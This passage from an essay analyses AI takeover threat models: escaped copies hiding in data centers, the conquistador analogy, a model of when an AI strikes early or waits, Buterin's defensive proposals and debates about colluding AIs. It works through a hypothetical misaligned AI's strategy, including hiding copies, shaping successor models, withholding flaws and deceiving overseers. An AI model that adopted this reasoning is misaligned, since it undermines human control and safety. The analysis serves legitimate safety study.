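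Karnofsky thinks slowing down the use of AI would not remove the danger. If people ran few AIs, most of the world's computers would be available to any AI that escaped, and it could make copies of itself on rented servers while posing as a trading firm.

A large number of copies would be hard to hide, though. On his assumptions, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second can run ten copies. If each chip uses about a kilowatt, including cooling, 300 million copies would need 30 gigawatts, about the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. A million copies would need 100 megawatts, which is normal for a data center but hard to explain to a power company as office use. Ten thousand copies would need one megawatt, which almost nobody would notice. More efficient chips would lower these figures, but a headquarters large enough to rival the human economy would still have to pass for a legitimate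 business and deal with inspectors, contractors and electricity bills.

Even 300 million copies of an AI cannot do physical work on their own. Karnofsky's AIs get that work from allies, from people who don't know whom they are working for, and from robots that companies have already put under AI control. They need human industry for years, but only some humans have to be on their side.

### Cortés and his allies

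Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses three historical cases of small groups taking over much larger societies: Hernán Cortés's conquest of the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of major ports around the Indian Ocean. He wrote the post several years before *AI 2027* and opened it by warning that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

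Cortés is the most instructive of the three for an attacker with no industry nearby. After an early attempt to control the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, he and his men fought their way out with heavy losses and took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city already considering rebellion. By the final assault in May 1521, Kokotajlo reports, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops, 16 cannons and 13 boats, along with 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. The Spaniards therefore made up about 0.5% to 1.2% of their own side.

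They later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. A few thousand colonists lived on the food, tribute and forced labor of millions of people rather than replacing them, and often ruled through local lords who kept their positions. An AI that did something similar would take over without industrial independence. AI Impacts' argument would then be a reason for the AI to spare most people rather than a reason its takeover would fail.

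In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short later talk, Kokotajlo said that he had since read some history books and his overall opinion had not changed. Cortés was not stronger than everyone else combined, and he only needed to be useful to one side of an existing conflict. Kokotajlo used this example to challenge what he saw as a simplistic model of military takeover, the common assumption that an attacker must be that strong.

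Historians usually give two other causes, disease and the allies' own aims, more weight than popular accounts do. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor within months of his taking power. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and his sons then fought a civil war. Pizarro met the winner with fewer than 200 men. Kokotajlo notes that smallpox killed people on all sides and caused general chaos. But the Spaniards suffered much less from it, because many had survived it as children. Without the epidemics, a small force might have had far fewer opportunities.

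Cortés's native allies also complicate the story of a thousand men conquering an empire. The Tlaxcalans were fighting an old enemy and had reason to think they were using the Spaniards. Some cities stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, and others joined Cortés and then left. Tlaxcala kept some privileges under Spanish rule for generations, so it got something from a bad bargain. One could describe the fall of Tenochtitlan as a war between native states in which foreigners with better weapons ended up in power.

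That description makes the comparison with AI more worrying in one way. The groups that did most of the conquering each expected to gain from it, and companies or countries competing with AI's help would have similar motives. The comparison is also selective because it draws on famous successes. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of the expedition's members are known to have survived.

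The Aztecs also couldn't cut off Cortés's supplies as easily as people could cut off an AI's. He could eat local food, retreat to a friendly city and receive ships from the Caribbean, while an AI in a data center relies on its opponents for electricity. The people of Tlaxcala had never heard of a conquistador when Cortés sought their help, but an official whom an AI asks for help has read stories in which such bargains end badly.

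### When waiting pays

A simple model can show when an AI would prefer to strike early and when it would prefer to build first. Let *s* be the chance that an early strike succeeds and the AI survives it. Let *h* be the yearly risk that people catch or replace the AI, *n* the number of years until industrial independence, and *q* the chance that an attempt made then succeeds. To win by waiting, the AI has to survive all *n* years and then succeed. The chance of that is (1 − *h*)ⁿ × *q*, and the AI should strike early if *s* is larger.

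If the yearly risk is 10 percent, the wait is five years and the chance of success at the end is 90 percent, waiting works with probability 0.9⁵ × 0.9 = 0.53. If the yearly risk is 50 percent, the probability drops to 0.03. The table gives the probability for other cases, always with *q* = 0.9. The numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured any of these risks.

| Yearly risk *h* | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
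|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Agent-5's position is close to the first entry, because it needs about two years and faces little real monitoring. Rivals that Sable cannot reach raise its yearly risk, and it strikes within months. The two stories differ less in the AI's strategy than in how safe it is while it waits.

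The time to independence matters just as much. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a humanoid prototype that can do everything a person can and 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Over 20 years, even a 10 percent yearly risk would reduce the chance to 0.11. So slow factories, which seem to make takeover harder, also make an early strike more attractive compared with waiting.

AI Impacts' argument affects *s*, which is the chance that a strike destroys humanity's ability to resist multiplied by the chance that the AI then survives. If those chances are 80 percent and 5 percent, *s* is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. An AI with a 0.53 chance of success from waiting would not strike at those odds. An AI that faced a 50 percent yearly risk for five years would, because its chance from waiting is 0.03. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect patience only from an AI that has time to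 wait.

The model leaves out several things:

- An AI can change its mind. If it waits but notices that people are about to catch it, it may still be able to strike. Suppose it gets such a warning half the time and a strike would then work 20 percent of the time. In the case with a 10 percent yearly risk, this raises the value of waiting from 0.53 to 0.57.
- The risks change over time. An AI that gains influence may lower *h*, and every robot that companies build makes an early strike easier to survive.
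- Being replaced may not be a loss. If the next version shares the AI's goals, the AI can leave the rest of the plan to it.
- An AI may have something to lose. If good behavior would get it a fifth of what it wants and a failed strike would get it nothing, it should not strike for a chance below 20 percent.

The largest omission is an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. For such an AI, the 5 percent chance of surviving no longer matters, and *s* in the example rises from 0.04 to 0.8. The need for industrial independence would then protect nobody. AI Impacts replies that the usual scenario assumes an AI with long-term goals, which it must survive to pursue. An AI without them would have less reason to seize resources or kill everyone. That is a fair answer about AIs that want power, but AI Impacts acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar.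 A person could also produce the same result by giving a destructive order to an AI that had no such wish.

### AIs that cannot wait

AI companies replace their models often, sometimes within months. A model that expects its developer to retire it next year has a yearly risk close to 100 percent, unless its successor will share its goals, so a five-year plan is of little use to it. It could try to shape its successor, as Agent-4 does, and as Sable does when it repeats certain thoughts so that training will build them into later versions. According to SuperSummary, Sable's method works because the engineers reinforce whatever thinking led to good results. The model could also cooperate, or act at once with poor odds.

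Even if each AI has poor odds of taking over, the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number of attempts. If ten AIs in a row each made an independent attempt with a 4 percent chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 percent. But the first failure would probably put people on guard and lower the odds for the rest. Karnofsky is less hopeful about this, because he expects some AIs to get caught causing trouble but doubts that the whole world would stop using AI as a result.

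People defending against takeover therefore have to guard against both an early strike and a slow build-up. An AI that picks the better option has a chance equal to the larger of *s* and (1 − *h*)ⁿ × *q*. Closer monitoring raises *h*, which makes waiting less likely to succeed, but it doesn't change *s*. Suppose an early strike has a 10 percent chance of success and independence takes five years. Raising the yearly risk of discovery from 10 to 36 percent then cuts the AI's best chance from 53 percent to 10. Beyond that point, the AI would do better to strike at once. Reducing its chance further would require defenses that make the strike fail, or monitoring that catches the AI before it can act.

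## Buterin's reply to AI 2027: what if the defenders have strong AI too?

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed defenses meant to make such a strike fail. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he accepts the scenario's technology for the sake of argument but objects that only the attacker benefits from it. In the story, AI has cured cancer and aging by 2029, yet a year later a disease can kill people about as easily as it can today. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

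In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on LessWrong with his own replies, and several other researchers joined the discussion. They mostly accepted that defenses could work in principle but disagreed about who would build them.

### Cleaner air, earlier warning and stronger immunity

The attack in *AI 2027* relies on diseases that spread unnoticed before they kill. Buterin would slow their spread with filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps. He would also use sensors to detect people's infections within hours and monitor the environment for unknown viruses. Treatments that strengthen the immune system would make each exposure less likely to cause an infection.

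Buterin guesses that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by a factor of 3 and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut, within the 10- to 20-fold range he claims. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, "even measles".

An outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case on average. In a population with no immunity, epidemiologists usually put that average at 12 to 18 for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known. Cutting transmission 18-fold would lower the average to between 0.67 and 1, so measles would die out or, at worst, hold steady. A tenfold cut would lower it only to between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would keep spreading. The claim about measles therefore holds only if transmission falls by nearly the full factor of 18, although a tenfold cut would be more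 than enough for most other airborne diseases.

The factors multiply only if each measure works equally well on the infections that the others fail to prevent. If a fifth of infections happen in places without clean air, air cleaning leaves 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.4 of all infections. That is a 2.5-fold cut instead of a fourfold one, and it lowers the combined reduction from 18-fold to about 11-fold. The measures may also overlap. Quarantine keeps sick people out of schools and offices, where filters would have helped most, and leaves them at home with their families.

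The figure of 18 also holds only if everyone has every measure. If each measure reaches only a share *a* of people or places, and people mix at random, the fraction of spread that remains is (1 − 3*a*/4) × (1 − 2*a*/3) × (1 − *a*/3). The table applies this formula to measles, starting from 15 new cases per case.

| Share that each measure reaches | Cut in spread | New measles cases per case |
|---|---|---|
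| 50% | 2.9-fold | 5.2 |
| 80% | 7.3-fold | 2.1 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.4 |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.8 |

Stopping measles would take about 97 percent adoption of the defenses. Stopping a disease that would otherwise spread from each case to three more people, roughly like the first strain of Covid, would take just over half. Lower adoption would still slow the spread. At 90 percent, one measles case leads to about five new cases in the fifth round of infection, compared with about 760,000 without defenses. But a designed disease might not resemble any existing one, and Buterin admits that his measures would not cover every weapon in the scenario, such as tiny drones.

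Near-universal adoption is hard even for a cheap measure that works. The measles vaccine has existed since the 1960s, yet outbreaks continue in places where coverage falls below the roughly 93 percent needed to stop the disease (1 − 1/15, assuming each case would infect 15 people if no one were immune).

Buterin's measures are much less common than vaccines. Some hospitals use filters and ultraviolet lamps, and many cities test sewage for particular viruses. Most homes, schools and offices have no special protection, and people usually learn they are ill from symptoms or from a test they chose to take. No country appears to have installed these defenses widely enough to test Buterin's figures. In the LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky pointed out that even Covid did not lead to massive investment in fast defenses. Another commenter guessed that fewer than 1 percent of people would prepare.

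Buterin agrees that many of his measures would be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but he replies that *AI 2027* describes a different world.

### Finding the flaws first

Buterin thinks computer security favors defenders in the long run, because a developer whose AI is as good as the attacker's can find a program's flaws before releasing it. Many security experts think instead that determined attackers will always find a way in. Buterin expects flaws to remain in unimportant software and in programs whose purpose is hard to specify, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He adds that if millions of copies of a superintelligent AI could not write secure code for those systems, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

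That is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence would be powerful in general but unable to defend a computer. But an attacker may need only one flaw, so defenders have to find almost all of them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. If the defenders fix 95, the attacker still has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of the other five. If they fix 99, the chance drops to 10 percent.

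A real test of the idea began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a small group of large American organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms that could not use the model. Each firm with access had been disclosing about 29 flaws a month, and the model added about 36 more. The firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, shifted toward looking for them in other companies' software, so those companies may have benefited too.

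The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 percent. Much of this could simply reflect more disclosures, since the share halves if disclosures double and attackers exploit as many flaws as before. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the number at large firms outside China. Mosk calls the decline in the share suggestive rather than established, and the data don't show whether users installed the fixes. The results are better evidence that defenders found flaws nobody was using than that they stopped attacks already under way. Removing unused flaws would still matter a great deal if attackers were about to get a much better model.

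Finding flaws has been easier than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that checking, disclosing and patching them now limited progress. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the company's public records about five months into the project. Of 26,153 possible flaws, the main record listed only 202 as fixed, and Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421, or under 2 percent. Some of the rest are probably false alarms. A large backlog is also compatible with Mosk's finding about repair speed, which covers only flaws that someone had reported or published.

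Attackers seemed slow to benefit from AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. But Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected the balance to shift toward attackers. An attacker's AI can easily tell whether it has succeeded, and it loses little when it fails. A defender's AI works on live systems, where a bad fix can do as much damage as an attack, so people have to approve what it does. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported in early November that the NCSC's head still saw no matching rise in exploitation but warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents.

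Three weeks later, the agency said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers were using familiar weaknesses, but faster and more cheaply. Google has reported an exception, an attacker with a tool, probably made with AI, for exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the latest models change the risks for every organization.

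Speed is a particular problem for defenders. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites an estimate that attackers start exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its disclosure. This average covers only exploited flaws, which make up about 1 to 2 percent of the flaws in Mosk's data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, called it uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and events since then have not settled the question. So far, AI has clearly helped defenders find flaws, but organizations that are slow to install fixes have become easier targets.

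In the Mythos trial, the defenders had the stronger AI, and it was working for them. The trial therefore supports Buterin's claim about what well-equipped defenders can do, but in *AI 2027* the attacker has the stronger AI. An AI could also leave some flaws out of its report to keep them for its own use.

### A personal AI and three preconditions

To protect people from persuasion, Buterin proposes an AI that runs on a person's own device, is loyal to that person and checks what other people and AIs tell them. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for scams and rumors. The personal AI could be somewhat weaker than the persuader and still protect the user, who would no longer face the persuader alone. Buterin also wants people to get their information from many separate places, so that no single AI can shape all of it.

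Giving everyone such an AI within a few years would be very hard, but Buterin thinks it may be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key company staff, many of whom already consult several AIs. This priority is sensible because the persuasion that matters in *AI 2027* happens among a few officials. Yudkowsky is skeptical that the tools would arrive in time. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced delusions, and why nobody had built it before the delusions appeared.

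Buterin's defenses would work only under three conditions. Consensus-1, the AI that controls the world by the end of the story, must not control all the local authorities that run physical security. It must not be able to hack every country's or city's defenses at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. Buterin thinks the first condition depends on choices that governments have yet to make. If they all bought their security systems from one company, for example, defenses such as better air filters would not help much.

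Buterin doesn't expect people to win easily even if all three hold. He argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that is already powerful, because it would have a lot to lose. For an AI choosing between striking and waiting, his defenses make a strike less likely to work. This argument is good for an AI as secure as Consensus-1, but such an AI could also weaken the defenses first.

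Deterrence would also leave Consensus-1 in charge, since people in the story lose control more than two years before the attack. Filters and sensors could save billions of lives in 2030 without giving anyone the power to switch the AI off. Kokotajlo agrees that Buterin's conditions could prevent a sudden, total victory, but doubts they would stop Consensus-1 from winning a war. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hacking and still face a robot army built by the world's two largest economies.

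### What if every strong AI is on the other side?

Kokotajlo's main objection is that people in the race ending have no trustworthy AI to build the defenses. They never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and American leaders would not trust an adviser built by DeepCent anyway. He imagines that the leading companies absorb or crush their smaller rivals during 2028. The advanced technologies of 2029 would then come almost entirely from AIs working together against people.

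Those AIs could fund many impressive defense projects and neglect the ones that would stop them. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could transform the economy, thinks this would be risky for them, because staff could ask the AI for its 50 best ideas for defense and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI had left out a good idea, the company would have reason to suspect it and could train it not to hold back.

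Kokotajlo doubts that an omission would convince anyone. He argues that outside experts could easily list ways for OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and that the company is probably not doing the best of them, yet most people don't conclude that OpenAI is evil. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, replied that pressure from nearly everyone at the company would be much more effective than complaints from a few outsiders. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI and whose doubters were junior staff. Davidson's test takes little enough effort to be worth running, but it is most likely to convince people who are already suspicious.

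### What a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo agrees that a trustworthy rival AI could defeat any particular plan, including a biological attack, if it deployed countermeasures in time. He fears that a rival six months behind the leading AI would be too far behind, because the leading AI might find a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their work. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would itself set a company back more than three months.

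Davidson thinks a six-month lag would be acceptable, because both a takeover and a large defensive buildup would need physical infrastructure that takes years to roll out. The value of a lead depends on what is growing. If some ability of the AIs doubles every month, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2⁶ = 64. If the number of robots doubles every year, the same lead gives the leader only about 1.4 times as many robots.

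Buterin had himself described how a small lead could grow, in a 2024 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. If every AI improves at the same exponential rate, he said, the ratios between their capabilities stay the same, but if the growth rate keeps rising, the leader pulls further ahead. In his worst case, one developer discovers something that lets it make all the other discoveries before anyone else.

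Davidson's argument is strongest against an AI that has to build factories before it can win, since defenders could build during the same years. It is weaker against an attack that needs little infrastructure, because defenders might still have to add protections to nearly every building in the world. In that case, slow construction would hurt the defenders more than the AI.

### Would the rivals collude?

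Having several strong AIs would not help if they all had bad goals and worked together. Finnveden expects that misaligned superintelligences with no trustworthy rival would probably overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. They would be able to communicate somehow, and they might find a way for each to keep some bargaining power afterwards.

Davidson asks why an AI would not make a deal with people instead. A single defector could expose all the others. People can also make binding promises through courts and contracts, whereas AIs plotting a coup are breaking the law and lying, so they have less reason to trust one another. An AI that cared little about resources beyond a certain point might accept a modest offer.

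Finnveden supports offering such deals but thinks there is less than a 50% chance that people would offer enough to AIs that wanted as much as possible. He also expects that once AIs became capable enough, people could no longer judge which one was telling the truth about the others. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argues that any deal with a superintelligence would be worthless, because people could not check or enforce it and the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. That objection is strongest when people have no other AI to help them. If several AIs with different goals were watching one another, the winner might lose something by breaking a deal, though nobody knows how stable such an arrangement would be.

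### How many independent AIs, and which of them to trust

The dispute therefore depends on how many strong AIs would exist, how independent they would be, and whether people could trust any of them. The 2026 evidence on the number is fairly encouraging. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a British government test in which a second developer's model scored 71.4 percent on expert hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos. The result came out about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. On another test, which Mosk cites, Mythos scored 57.2 and OpenAI's best model scored 40.7, so the size of a lead depends on the test used.

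Models that anyone can download are further behind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in a July test, Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model of this kind, completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The gap matters for Buterin's plan because a personal AI that runs on its owner's device would probably be a downloadable model. Buterin warns against treating such models as simply bad for safety, and Kokotajlo agrees. Both also reject the idea that one well-meaning company should win the race and build a single dominant AI.

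There can be fewer independent AIs than companies. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, argues that even hundreds of developers would use similar methods and data, so their AIs might share the same faults. Suppose each of five AIs has a 20 percent chance of being trustworthy. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is trustworthy is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. If the five are either all trustworthy or all untrustworthy, the probability is still 20 percent.

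Martin reported that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real computer systems during security tests. Testers usually ask the model to break into something, so these incidents are weak evidence about the models' goals. They do show that systems from competing companies can go wrong in similar ways.

People would also have to know which AI to trust. Lifland, Kokotajlo's coauthor, suggested that being able to check an AI's goals in 2028 might matter more than being able to build a trustworthy human-level AI. The AIs would then have to keep people from discovering a reliable test, perhaps for years. Lifland thinks a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat better than people.
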